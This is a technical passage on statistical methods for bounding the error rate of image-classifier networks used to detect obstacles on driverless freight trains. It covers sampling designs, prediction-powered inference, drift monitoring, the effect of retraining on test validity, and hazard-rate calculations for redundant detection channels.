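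Suppose a network misclassifies 0.5% of the images in a group that makes up 95% of the total, and 30% of the images in the remaining 5%. Then p is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 30% = 1.975%. The products W_h √(p_h(1 − p_h)) are 0.0670 and 0.0229, so the small group should get 0.0229/0.0899, or about a quarter, of the labels. The variance of the estimate is then 0.0081/n, compared with 0.0194/n for a random sample, so a random sample needs about 2.4 times as many labels to reach the same variance.

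| Allocation | Labels in the small group | Labels for a margin of 0.1 points at 99.9% | Errors found per 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | About 5% | 184,900 | 20 |
| Groups in proportion to size | 5% | 145,400 | 20 |
| Optimal | 25% | 77,200 | 80 |
| Half to each group | 50% | 95,800 | 150 |
| Groups in proportion to their errors | 76% | 184,900 | 230 |

In the last row, the small group gets 76% of the labels, matching its share of the errors. This leaves so few labels for the large group that the variance is exactly p(1 − p)/n, the same as for a random sample. The limit is therefore no better, even though the tester finds over eleven times as many errors.

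Nobody knows the group error rates in advance, so the tester has to guess them or label a small pilot sample. A bad guess wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate. In the table, even a crude half-and-half split gets most of the benefit.

The tester must be able to sort images without their labels, which rules out the Bremen classes of missed obstacles because they depend on the label. The tester can instead sort by the network's confidence in its answer (its largest softmax value), the time of day or the weather, which are available for every image.

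The method reduces the number of images that must be labelled, but not the number that must be collected. The optimal plan uses about 19,700 images from the small group, and the tester has to collect about 393,000 unlabelled images to find them. The tester can also estimate the group weights from this collection, and the sampling error in those estimates raises the margin only from 0.100 to about 0.105 percentage points.

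In tests for missed obstacles on a railway, a team that stages a person on the track already knows the label, so most of the work is in staging the scene. The team can still use groups, by staging more scenes of the kind where the network misses obstacles more often. In the earlier example, 30% of obstacles appeared at night, and the network missed 10% of those and 1% of the others. Optimal allocation would stage 56% of the scenes at night and need about 28% fewer scenes than a random plan.

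Wrong group weights bias the estimate. If 40% of obstacles really appear at night, the true miss rate is 4.6%, which is above the 4% that Peleska and colleagues tolerate, but the tester will keep getting estimates near 3.7%, below that limit.

### A limit when some groups show no errors

If every group has many errors, the tester can add z standard errors to p̂, as in the normal limit for a simple random sample. This fails when errors are few, because a group with no observed errors adds nothing to the estimated variance.

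With 300 labels in the large group above and 100 in the small one, the large group shows no errors in 22% of tests. When that happens and the small group shows 30 errors, the estimate is 1.5% and the normal 95% limit is 1.88%, which is below the true value of 1.975%.

A safe alternative is to split α between the groups, calculate an exact binomial limit for each, and add the limits using the same weights. At 97.5% confidence each, the limits are 1.22% for the large group and 39.98% for the small one. The combined limit is 0.95 × 1.22% + 0.05 × 39.98% = 3.16%, which holds with at least 95% confidence at any sample size.

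Adding separate limits is safer but widens the margin, because it allows for unlucky samples in both groups at once. In the large campaign with 77,200 labels, the margin would be about 0.146 percentage points instead of 0.100. A plain random sample of the same size has a margin of 0.155, so most of the benefit of dividing the images into groups would be lost. A sensible plan is to use the combined variance when the tester expects hundreds of errors in every group's sample, and separate exact limits when some samples may contain none. The tester should make this choice before seeing the results.

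A Bayesian tester can avoid the problem by giving each group its own beta distribution and simulating the weighted sum. With uniform priors, the small example gives a 95% limit of about 2.5%, which is lower than 3.16% but depends on the priors.

### Weighting single images

Importance sampling does without groups. Every image i in a pool of N gets its own selection probability q_i, and the tester draws n images with these probabilities. Let z_i be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The estimate, named after Hansen and Hurwitz, is

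p̂ = (1/n) Σ z_i/(N q_i)

An error on an image that was four times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample counts as a quarter of an error, and an error on an image that was a tenth as likely counts as ten. On average, these weights exactly cancel the uneven selection for any probabilities q_i, as long as none is zero.

The variance depends heavily on the sampling probabilities q_i. If e_i is the chance that the network is wrong on image i, the variance is lowest when q_i is proportional to √e_i. In the two-group example, random sampling needs 2.3 times as many labels as this choice. Making q_i proportional to e_i saves no labels, for the same reason as in the last row of the table.

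A single error on an image that the tester expected the network to classify correctly can make the estimate far too high. Suppose the tester labels 200 images, and one of them was 50 times less likely to be drawn than in a random sample because the network was very confident about it. If the network is wrong, this error counts as 50 errors and adds 25 percentage points to the estimate. In most campaigns no such error turns up, and the estimate is a little too low.

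Setting a minimum selection probability limits how much any one error can count. If half of the draws are purely random, for example, no error can count as more than two. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a bound that holds at any sample size, but with 77,200 labels its margin would be 1.3 percentage points. In practice, testers use normal approximations, which are reliable only with many errors and no extreme weights.

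### Methods built for neural networks

Confidence is an obvious way to group images. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) put the 80% of images with the highest confidence in one group and split the rest into two groups of 10%. It gave 20% of the labels to the large group and 40% to each of the small ones. For three small networks that read MNIST digits, the variance of the estimate was 0.20 to 0.38 times that from a random sample. For networks trained on swapped labels, for example with every 8 labelled as 0 and every 0 as 8, it was 2.9 to 3.8 times that from a random sample.

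The allocation explains most of this loss. If confidence were unrelated to errors, all three groups would have the same error rate, and the variance would be 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25 times that of a random sample. The badly trained networks were often confident and wrong, and those errors were in the group with the fewest labels for its size. A tester has little reason to rely on a network's confidence while its accuracy is still in doubt.

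Li and colleagues therefore prefer the outputs of the last hidden layer. They divide each neuron's output range into 20 sections and look for a test set whose outputs fall into the sections in nearly the same proportions as those of the whole pool. Their program starts with 30 random images. It then repeatedly draws 300 random groups of five images and adds the group that brings the test set's proportions closest to the pool's. The estimate is the error rate on the chosen images.

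They ran 20 experiments on MNIST digits, on ImageNet photographs with the networks VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and on a driving data set where the network predicts a steering angle. The variance was 0.38 to 0.71 times that of a random sample, so about half the labels were enough. The Bremen team hoped to get this kind of saving from knowing the network's internals. The saving was smallest, about 30%, for the most accurate network, which is the case closest to a safety application.

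The method did less well in a later comparison, *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021). With 200 labels, it was more precise than random sampling on only two of five combinations of network and data set. The paper's own method, DeepEST, is designed to find many errors while also estimating the error rate. It picks 80% of its images using a score that flags likely errors by low confidence, high surprise adequacy or a combination of the two, and picks the rest at random.

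On MNIST with the LeNet-5 network, the version of DeepEST guided by confidence found an average of 65 errors among 200 images, compared with fewer than three in a random sample. The claimed gain is 5 to 30 times as many errors, but on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, DeepEST found at most 2.3 times as many.

The confidence version of DeepEST gave less precise estimates than random sampling in all five cases. In the worst case, VGG-16 on the ten-class set CIFAR-10, its mean squared error was about seven times as high. The version using the combined score did better than random sampling in three cases and worse in two. These results are roughly what the theory predicts for a method that samples where the errors are, and they make DeepEST more useful for debugging than for calculating a limit.

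Guerriero and colleagues also object that random samples make good networks look perfect. In one of their small-budget experiments, 18 of 30 random samples contained no errors, so the estimated accuracy was 100%. The objection is fair for a bare estimate but not for a confidence limit, because after 50 images without an error, the exact 95% upper limit on the error probability is still 5.8%.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a larger study by the same three researchers, compares eight designs. They tested nine classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and two networks that predict steering angles, with 50 to 800 labels and 33,000 runs in total. They selected images using confidence, measures of surprise or, for steering, the error of a network that reconstructs the image. Their stratified design sorts the images into ten groups by score and gives more labels to large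 groups with widely spread scores. It ranked among the best three designs for precision in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Simple random sampling ranked among the best three in 12 of the 24 cases, although it uses no extra information. With 200 labels, the researchers concluded that all the designs except DeepEST and one other estimated accuracy about equally well. That other design picks a group with probability proportional to its total score, then picks an image within the group. Its estimates were sometimes far off, because an image that the classifier got wrong with high confidence fell into a rarely picked group and so received a very large weight.

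Active testing tries to catch confident errors by asking a different model where the network is likely to fail. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, call this model a surrogate. After each label, the program can retrain the surrogate and update the selection probabilities. Since it never picks the same image twice, the weights need a correction. If the pool has N images, the budget is M labels, and q_m is the probability of the m-th choice, that image gets the weight

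v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1)

If images are chosen uniformly at random, each weight is 1. When 200 images are labelled from a pool of 10,000, the first image chosen gets a weight of 0.12 if it was ten times as likely to be picked as in a uniform draw, and 9.8 if it was a tenth as likely. Kossen and colleagues also set a minimum selection probability for every image to keep the weights bounded.

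Their experiments show why the surrogate should differ from the network. They trained a ResNet-18 on only 250 Fashion-MNIST images of clothing. Choosing test images by the network's own uncertainty was worse than choosing at random. A random forest, a much simpler model, made the best surrogate, apparently because it makes different mistakes. With full training sets, they used an ensemble of networks as the surrogate. Active testing needed about a quarter of the labels on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half on CIFAR-100.

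Most of these results are for average cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, though the saving was similar for accuracy on CIFAR-10. The image results are also medians over many runs, so they don't show the occasional run in which one heavily weighted error ruins the estimate. Those runs matter to an assessor who asks for 99.9% confidence. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), a follow-up, notes that such methods typically ignore every cost except labelling. That assumption fits a hospital with a large archive of scans better than a team that has to stage obstacles.

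### Correcting machine-made labels

A tester can also have a machine label the whole pool and use a few true labels to correct for its mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach under that name, and it requires no assumptions about the machine's accuracy. For an image classifier, the machine might be a much larger network that is too slow to run on a train.

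Let f be 1 if the tested network disagrees with the machine's label and 0 if it agrees, and let y be the same for the true label. The estimate is

p̂ = (average of f over the pool) + (average of y − f over the images with true labels)

The second average measures how far off the first is, even if the first is badly wrong. With a very large pool, nearly all the remaining variance comes from the images on which y and f differ.

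Suppose the network errs on 2% of images, and the machine's labels expose 80% of these errors and wrongly flag 0.4% of the correct answers. Then y and f differ on only 0.8% of images, and the tester needs about 2.5 times fewer true labels than with a random sample alone. But if the machine's labels expose only 20% of the errors and wrongly flag 2% of the correct answers, y and f differ on 3.6% of images, and the tester needs 1.8 times as many true labels as with a random sample alone. This could easily happen if the machine misses the same dark boulders as the network.

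A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies f by a factor λ in both averages. Setting λ to 0 ignores the machine. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ even when the machine is biased. With the best λ and a very large pool, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of an estimate from the true labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between y and f. In the good case above, ρ is 0.80 and the tester needs 2.7 times fewer true labels. In the bad case, ρ is 0.17 and the tester saves only about 3%, but using the machine does not make the estimate worse.

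Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians have used these formulas for decades under other names. For yes-or-no errors, stratified sampling can improve on them. The tester treats the flagged and unflagged images as two groups and divides the true labels optimally between them, with 11% going to the flagged group. In the good case, this needs about a quarter as many true labels as a random sample. If errors are scarce, the tester can compute exact limits for each group.

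The usual confidence limits for prediction-powered inference are normal approximations, so they are unreliable when errors are rare, as before. With 200 true labels in the good case, y and f have a 20% chance of agreeing on all of them. The estimated standard error of the correction is then zero, and the limit is barely above the machine's own estimate.

Mani and colleagues found that, because estimating λ adds error, PPI++ beats the true labels alone for normally distributed data only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.01 with 10,000, so it hardly matters in a large campaign. More seriously, using the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the margin makes the interval too narrow. On a protein data set with 20 labels, the interval contained the true value only 87% of the time. The remedy is to split the labels in two, choose λ on one half,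 calculate the estimate on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates.

Training the machine on the test labels causes a similar error. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation with 200 true labels. When the same labels were used for training and testing, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 87.1% of runs. Splitting the labels raised this to 94.0%, and correcting the variance raised it to 94.2%.

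The intervals are even less reliable when the images are video frames. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) studied television news in which a face recognition system identified politicians. Standard PPI++ treats the images as independent, and its 95% intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time. The cluster-robust version adds up the deviations within each cluster before calculating the variance, so frames from one recording can be correlated in any way. Its intervals can reach 95% coverage, but only with many independent clusters. The method works even if the tester has labelled only some of the frames in a recording.

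*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of true labels a study needs. These reduce to the ordinary formulas if the machine's labels are uninformative. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of several machines with different prices. Its method sends each item to a suitable subset of the machines and collects more true labels where the machines leave the most uncertainty.

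Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) combine machine labels with active selection in *Pro-Active Inference*. After each true label, their program can update the machine and then choose the next item from everything still unlabelled. Across eight data sets, this was usually more efficient than an earlier method that considers items in a fixed order and can't return to one it has skipped. Compared with uniform sampling or plain prediction-powered inference, the adaptivity sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Their first formula sometimes underestimated the variance when there were few true labels, so they added a correction that vanishes as the number of labels grows.

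## What happens to the bound when the network or its surroundings change

An upper confidence limit applies to one network and one distribution of images. A freight train stays in service for years, during which the railway may move it to another line or fit a new camera, and engineers may retrain the network. After any of these changes, a limit that was correct when it was calculated may no longer hold.

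### New proportions of the same images

In the two-group example, the network misclassifies 0.5% of the images in a large group and 30% in a small one, and p is 1.975%. Suppose the small group consists of foggy images, and the railway moves the train to a line where fog makes up 15% of images instead of 5%. The error probability is now

0.85 × 0.5% + 0.15 × 30% = 4.925%

Nobody has touched the network, but p is about 2.5 times as high.

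If the test kept separate counts for each group, the tester can recompute the confidence limit in the same way. In the small test with 300 clear images (no errors) and 100 foggy ones (30 errors), the exact group limits were 1.22% and 39.98%, and both hold at once with at least 95% confidence. With the new shares, the combined limit rises from 3.16% to 7.03%. The recalculation needs no new labels, and the tester may try any shares after seeing the results, because the group limits don't depend on the shares. If the railway knows only that fog makes up at most 15% of images, 7.03% is still a valid limit.

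Reweighting also increases the sampling error. For a campaign of 145,400 images, split between the groups in proportion to their original shares, the margin grows from 0.1 to about 0.25 percentage points, because the 7,270 foggy images now have three times as much weight.

The same calculation works when the classes become more or less common, which Holzinger and Colletti (2026) call "label shift" in *Drift Happens*. If the share of images with an obstacle falls from a half to a tenth, misses fall from 2% of all images to 0.4%, but the network still misses 4% of obstacles. A limit on the miss rate among obstacle images therefore still holds after label shift, but the Bremen grey-box limit does not, because its denominator is all images.

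The Bremen equivalence classes are not useful as groups here, because the error rate within each class is 0% or 100% by definition. Fog would instead change the class probabilities, and the tester would have to label new images to measure the change.

### When nobody knows the new proportions

A more general bound uses the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of images. The images that the network gets wrong form such a set, so p can't rise by more than this distance. For a list of groups, the distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in their shares:

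½ × (|0.85 − 0.95| + |0.15 − 0.05|) = 0.10

The bound on the new p is 1.975% + 10%, or 11.975%. The real increase is only 2.95 points, because 10% of the images change from clear to foggy and each change raises the chance of an error by 29.5 points. The bound covers the worst case, a rise of 100 points per changed image, in which the network classified every lost image correctly and gets every new one wrong.

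This is often too loose to use. To keep the bound below 4%, the distance must stay below about 0.02, and a rise in fog from 5% to just over 7% would exceed that. At 7% fog, the true p would still be less than 2.6%.

The distance is also hard to measure. The figure of 0.10 assumes that the images within each group haven't changed, and a tester who compares whole images may find a much larger distance. A new camera that makes every picture slightly brighter could bring the distance close to 1, even if the network gave the same answers as before. The tester also can't measure the distance by directly comparing two collections of photographs, because they will almost never have an identical picture in common. If the tester has a limit for each group, the highest one (39.98% here) still bounds the error for any mixture of the groups.

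### Error rates on new images

Reweighting assumes that the error rate within each group stays the same. It fails if the fog on the new line is thicker, or if obstacles of a familiar type appear in front of unfamiliar backgrounds. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) tested the effect of backgrounds with composite photographs. On new photographs, the hardest pairing of objects with backgrounds lowered accuracy by 7.1 percentage points compared with random pairings. A tester who grouped the images only by object would have missed this drop.

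In the best-known measurement of such changes, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 1.6% on the original test set, and the upper limit of the 95% interval was 1.9%. Its error rate on the new test set was 4.5%.

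Recht and colleagues split such a drop in accuracy into three parts: overfitting to the old test set, a difference between the two distributions, and sampling error. Sampling error accounts for at most about one percentage point. They think overfitting is also unlikely, because the networks kept almost the same ranking and the most accurate ones lost the least, which leaves the difference between the distributions. When they chose only the easiest candidate images, the networks' accuracies almost exactly matched those on the original ImageNet test set, so small decisions about which images to keep had a large effect on the error rate.

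Drops of this kind have not gone away:

| Classifier and change | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 network of 2019, new test set | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Best ImageNet network of 2019, new test set | 17.1% | 27.8% |
| Average of 36 ImageNet classifiers, same new set, 2026 | 21% | 28% |
| ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, same new set, 2026 | 22.9% | 33.9% |
| Convolutional networks on school portraits, later years, 2026 | 7.2% | 21.0% |

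The third row comes from *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) and the fourth from *Fast and Useful* (2026), where the same ResNet-50 got 79% of sketches wrong.

Some of the ImageNet drop may come from the labels. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, compared 315 networks on the old and new sets. Accuracy fell by about 6 to 14 points when only one label counted as correct, but by 0 to 11 points when any valid label did. They conclude that the drop comes largely from accepting only one label per image.

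It is hard to be sure, because the extra labels for the old and new images came from different annotation projects. These found several valid labels on about 16% of the old images and 48% of the new ones. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, have since found several valid labels on 33.3% of the old images. If the old images had too few accepted answers in the comparison, the remaining gap looks smaller than it is. A railway test should suffer less from this, since the classifier only has to detect whether there is an obstacle.

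The last row of the table shows the effect of time. Holzinger and Colletti trained networks to tell male from female school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013, then tested them on portraits from later years than the training data. The convolutional networks were the most accurate at first and lost the most accuracy, almost 14 points. A small drop is a poor reason to choose a network, because a simple network without convolutions lost only 7 points but classified just 62% of the later portraits correctly, against 79% for the convolutional ones.

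*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) attributes part of a similar drop to portraits becoming harder to classify rather than to networks being out of date. The distinction matters to an engineer deciding whether to retrain, but it doesn't affect the limit on p, because p includes errors on harder images too.

### Noticing a change during operation

Peleska and colleagues expect the train's sensors to detect some changes. In dense fog, successive images look identical and show no shapes, and in heavy snow they resemble white noise, so the system can report a fault and stop the train. This check could fail to detect light fog, in which the network still works but misses more obstacles.

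A statistical monitor looks for smaller changes. Sun and Lampert (2019), in *KS(conf)*, use the network's confidence, meaning its largest softmax value, and need no labels during operation:

1. Before operation, run the network on n validation images and sort the confidences. Give the k-th smallest the value k/(n + 1), and interpolate between them. This function, F, converts any confidence into its approximate rank, from 0 to 1.
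2. During operation, collect a batch of m images and convert their confidences with F. If nothing has changed, the converted values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Sort the converted values z_1 to z_m, and find the largest gap between their distribution and an even spread. This is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest of all the values z_k − (k − 1)/m and k/m − z_k.
4. Raise an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold of about √(ln(2/φ)/(2m)), where φ is the accepted rate of false alarms.

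For example, three images with converted values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 give a statistic of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With φ = 1%, the exact threshold for three images is 0.83, so there is no alarm. For ten images the threshold is 0.49, so ten values all below 0.4 would raise an alarm. For 1,000 images it is 0.051.

Sun and Lampert tested the monitor on five ImageNet networks. With batches of 1,000 and φ = 1%, it detected every batch of animals from ten species absent from the training classes, every batch of video frames from another data set, and every "frozen" batch that repeated one image. A simpler test of the average confidence completely missed four of the ten species, including the bobcat, on which the networks were more confident than on familiar images.

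Judging images one at a time works much worse. The detection rate of any such test exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most the total-variation distance between the old and new confidence distributions, which was below 0.2 for the unfamiliar animals. Some systems produce several outputs per image that can be checked against each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates known points on a runway, so a monitor can test whether the predicted points are consistent with one another. This check isn't possible when the only output is "no obstacle".

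The monitor would probably detect the increase in fog from 5% to 15% if the foggy images had the lowest confidence. The statistic would then be about 0.10, twice the threshold for 1,000 images, though with a batch of 100 the monitor would usually miss the increase. But if the network were as confident in fog as in clear weather, the statistic would not change, even though p would still rise to 4.925%.

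Sun and Lampert also found that the monitor did not detect mild pixel noise or mirrored images from any network's confidences, even in batches of 10,000. For NASNetAlarge, the most accurate of the five networks, it needed 30 images to detect that 60% of pixels were dead, but 1,000 when 80% were dead, because at 80% the confidences were almost back to normal. Someone who can alter each image so that its confidence stays the same can also defeat the test. An alarm shows only that the confidences have changed, and with a large enough batch the test will detect changes that don't affect p.

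The threshold also assumes that the images are independent, but successive video frames are not. If the train used one image a minute to reduce the dependence, a batch of 1,000 would take almost 17 hours to collect, and a false alarm would occur about every 70 days at φ = 1%.

New kinds of obstacle are harder to detect because obstacles are so rare. In the earlier example, 400 of the 864,000 images a day show an obstacle, or 0.046%. Even if every obstacle were of a new kind, the confidence distribution could shift by no more than 0.00046. The threshold only falls to that level after about 12 million independent images, which would take more than 23 years to collect at one a minute. This kind of monitor can warn of a dirty lens or a change in the scenery, but the railway has to track new kinds of obstacle through incident reports and inspections.

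### Retraining after a failed test

If too many images fit none of the known classes, Gleirscher and colleagues retrain the network on more images, determine the new classes and repeat the verification runs. Peleska and colleagues also retrain the network, or change its structure, if its decisions depend on the same parts of the image as a second detection channel's. Each retrained network has its own p, so it needs its own test.

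Repeating tests until one succeeds increases the risk of approving a bad network. Suppose every version has a p just above the permitted value, so that each passes a fresh test with probability α. The chance that at least one of r versions passes is 1 − (1 − α)^r:

| Attempts | α = 5% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 2.0% |

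A team that keeps testing new versions will eventually get one to pass, even if none meets the requirement. The risk of a false pass is lower if the versions are clearly bad, but not negligible. If the requirement is an error probability of at most 4%, the test is 74 images without an error, and every version has an error probability of 5%, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is about 20%.

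The remedy is to divide α among the attempts. With five planned attempts and a total α of 0.1%, each test uses 0.02%, so showing that p is at most 4% takes 209 error-free images instead of 170. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, attempt j can use α/(j(j + 1)). These shares (α/2, α/6, α/12, ...) never add up to more than α. The tenth attempt would need 285 error-free images.

Fresh images solve a different problem. If the engineers add the failed test images to the training set, the next version may simply memorise them, and a second test on the same images would say little about new ones. Choosing between versions on one test set can mislead as well. Suppose 100 versions all have a p of 2% and make their errors independently. On the same 1,000 images, the best will typically make about ten errors, and its 95% limit will be 1.7%, which is too low. Dividing α by 100 raises the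 limit to 2.5%. (Real versions tend to make the same errors, so the best of them would stand out less.)

Collecting a fresh test set for every version is expensive when a team has to stage the obstacles. An independent assessor can instead keep one set hidden and reuse it a few times. Suppose the engineers have three attempts and are told only "failed" until a version passes. The second version is the one they build after one "failed", and the third is the one they build after two. If the random choices in training are fixed in advance, only three versions can ever reach the test, so testing each at level α/3 is enough, even on the same images.

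If the assessor also reveals how many of the 1,000 images the network misclassified, the second version can depend on which of 1,001 possible counts the engineers were told, and the third can depend on two such counts. The same argument would then have to cover about a million possible versions. The assessor should therefore reveal as little as possible and replace the test images after a pass.

Recht and colleagues' results suggest that years of reusing test sets did little harm to the ranking of image classifiers. This is reassuring for research, but an assessor can't use it to set a limit at 99.9% confidence.

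### Evidence from an earlier version

Pooling the old version's test results with the new version's assumes that the new version is at least as good, even if the change is as small as rounding the weights to suit the train's computer. Retraining could break this assumption. For example, a network retrained to recognise fallen wires could become worse at recognising boulders. If the old version classified 3,000 images without an error and the new one 300, the pooled 95% limit is 0.09%, but the limit from the new version's results alone is 1.0%. Counting each old image as a tenth of an image gives 0.5%, but the data don't justify that weight.

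There is a safer way to use the old result. Wherever the two versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so

new p ≤ old p + probability that the versions disagree

The tester can measure how often the old and new versions disagree without labeling any images. Suppose the old version had a limit of 2.10% on its overall error probability, and the versions disagree on 500 of 100,000 new random images. The 99.9% limit on disagreement is 0.57%, so the new version's error probability is at most 2.67%, with at least 99.8% confidence. To find out whether the new version is better, the tester needs to label only the 500 images on which they disagree. If the new version is right on 350 of them and the old one on 150, the estimated error rate has fallen by 0.2 percentage points.

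This requires that the engineers did not train on the new images and that the surroundings have not changed since the original test. It also saves little labelling work for staged obstacles, because the team already knows their labels. For these obstacles, the old images are more useful than the old results. If the old images still represent the line and the assessor has kept them hidden from the engineers, running the new version on them takes almost no work and gives a separate upper limit on its error probability, provided that the assessor counts the run as another attempt.

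## From the error bound to a system hazard rate

An upper confidence limit on p is a probability per image, but a railway authority judges a train by its dangerous failures per hour of operation. The highest rate of such failures that the authority accepts is called the tolerable hazard rate. Gleirscher and colleagues use 10⁻⁷ per hour for missed obstacles. At that rate, a train running around the clock would miss one obstacle about every 1,140 years, and a fleet of 1,000 such trains would miss one about every 14 months.

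This rate belongs to SIL-3, the second strictest of the four safety integrity levels in the railway standards. Gleirscher and colleagues consider it strict enough because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. Peleska and colleagues add that this may not hold for trains carrying dangerous goods, and they would keep a driver aboard those. The rate isn't official, because the railway standards they consulted did not yet cover driverless trains.

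In the hazard model, an obstacle or degraded image occurs twice a day. A single network that misses 4% of these would miss 3.3 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is 33,000 times the tolerable rate. The design therefore uses six detection channels.

### Six channels and the five steps

The channels come in pairs, called modules. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. One channel uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing without machine learning (or a differently trained network). If either channel reports an obstacle, the module's voter passes the report on. Three modules feed a second voter, which brakes the train unless all three agree that the track is clear. The train drives towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it or a voter fails.

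Gleirscher and colleagues assess this design in five steps:

1. Draw a fault tree for one module. It starts from the hazard, a report of "no obstacle" when there is one, and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Either the channels disagree and the voter mishandles the disagreement, or both channels fail at once.
2. Test each channel to estimate its miss probability. For the neural network, this is the campaign with equivalence classes. For the conventional channel, a class is a set of images that take the same path through the program code.
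3. Test whether the two channels of a module fail independently.
4. Build a Markov model of the module and calculate how often it misses an obstacle.
5. Combine three modules and compare the resulting rate with the tolerable one.

The fault tree includes only random hardware faults and classification errors. It leaves out systematic faults in the hardware and ordinary software because engineers develop both to SIL-4, the strictest safety integrity level.

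A Markov model consists of states and the rates at which a system moves between them. Here the states follow one image as both channels sense it, classify it and send their answers to the voter. A program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all routes that start with an obstacle and end with "no obstacle" and no fault warning. Gleirscher and colleagues leave the two miss probabilities as unknowns, so the result is a formula into which an assessor can later put measured values. Sensor and voter faults turn out to matter very little, and the module's miss probability is practically the product of the two channels' probabilities:

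0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

(The ranges in the publications don't quite fit this. For channel probabilities from 0.02 to 0.1, Peleska and colleagues give module probabilities from 0.0001 to 0.005, but the product runs from 0.0004 to 0.01.)

With two events in 24 hours, one module misses

(2/24) × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ obstacles per hour

The 2023 paper printed 6 × 10⁻⁵, an arithmetic slip that the later report corrects. Three independent modules miss

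(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ obstacles per hour

| Design, with each channel missing 4% independently | Missed obstacles per hour | Compared with the tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 33,000 times as high |
| One module | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 times as high |
| Two modules that must agree | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | Twice as high |
| Three modules, two of which must agree | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | Six times as high |
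| Three modules that must all agree | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 290 times lower |

Requiring all modules to agree causes many false alarms, because any one of the six channels can stop the train. If each channel independently raises a false alarm on 4% of clear images, at least one does so on 1 − 0.96⁶, or 22%, of clear images. At ten images a second, that is about two alarms a second. The train would have to wait until several images gave the same result, which would also delay or suppress some real alarms. The hazard model doesn't include such a rule. Peleska and colleagues hope to eventually adopt the design in which two of three modules must agree. By the same formula, each channel could then miss no more than 2.5% of obstacles.

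The final voter is also a weak point. SIL-4 allows up to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, so a voter that barely met this limit would fail about 30 times as often as the six channels together, though the total hazard rate would still be below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Peleska and colleagues acknowledge that adding modules doesn't make the voter safer, and they leave a redundant voter to future work.

### Upper limits in place of estimates

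The 4% is an assumed value, and an assessor would replace it with an upper confidence limit for each channel. In the grey-box example the limit is 2.09% of all images, or 4.18% of obstacle images. If all six channels had this limit, the result would be

(2/24) × 0.0418⁶ = 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is 30% higher than before and does not change the verdict. Each of the six limits has a confidence level of 99.9%, so all six hold simultaneously with at least 99.4% confidence.

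A much smaller test would lead to the same conclusion. Suppose each channel misses 40 of 1,000 obstacle images. The exact upper limit on its miss probability, at 99.9% confidence, is then about 6.3%. The system's calculated hazard rate is 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, 19 times lower than the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. It would not reach the tolerable rate until each channel missed 10% of obstacles.

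The hundreds of thousands of images in the Bremen campaigns therefore have almost no effect on whether this system passes. The calculated hazard rate is low almost entirely because six probabilities are multiplied, which is correct only if the channels fail independently.

### Channels that fail together

If the six channels always missed the same obstacles, they would be no better than one channel, and the rate would be 3.3 × 10⁻³ per hour, nearly ten million times the rate for independent channels. Testing each channel separately would give the same results in both cases.

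Even a small overlap is enough to fail the requirement. Suppose that 1% of each channel's misses are on obstacles that all six channels miss. These alone give

(2/24) × 0.01 × 0.04 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is over 300 times the tolerable rate, even if all the other misses are independent. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, and often assume 1% to 10% for redundant hardware. The beta factor would have to be below 0.003%, or one miss in 33,000, to stay within 10⁻⁷ per hour.

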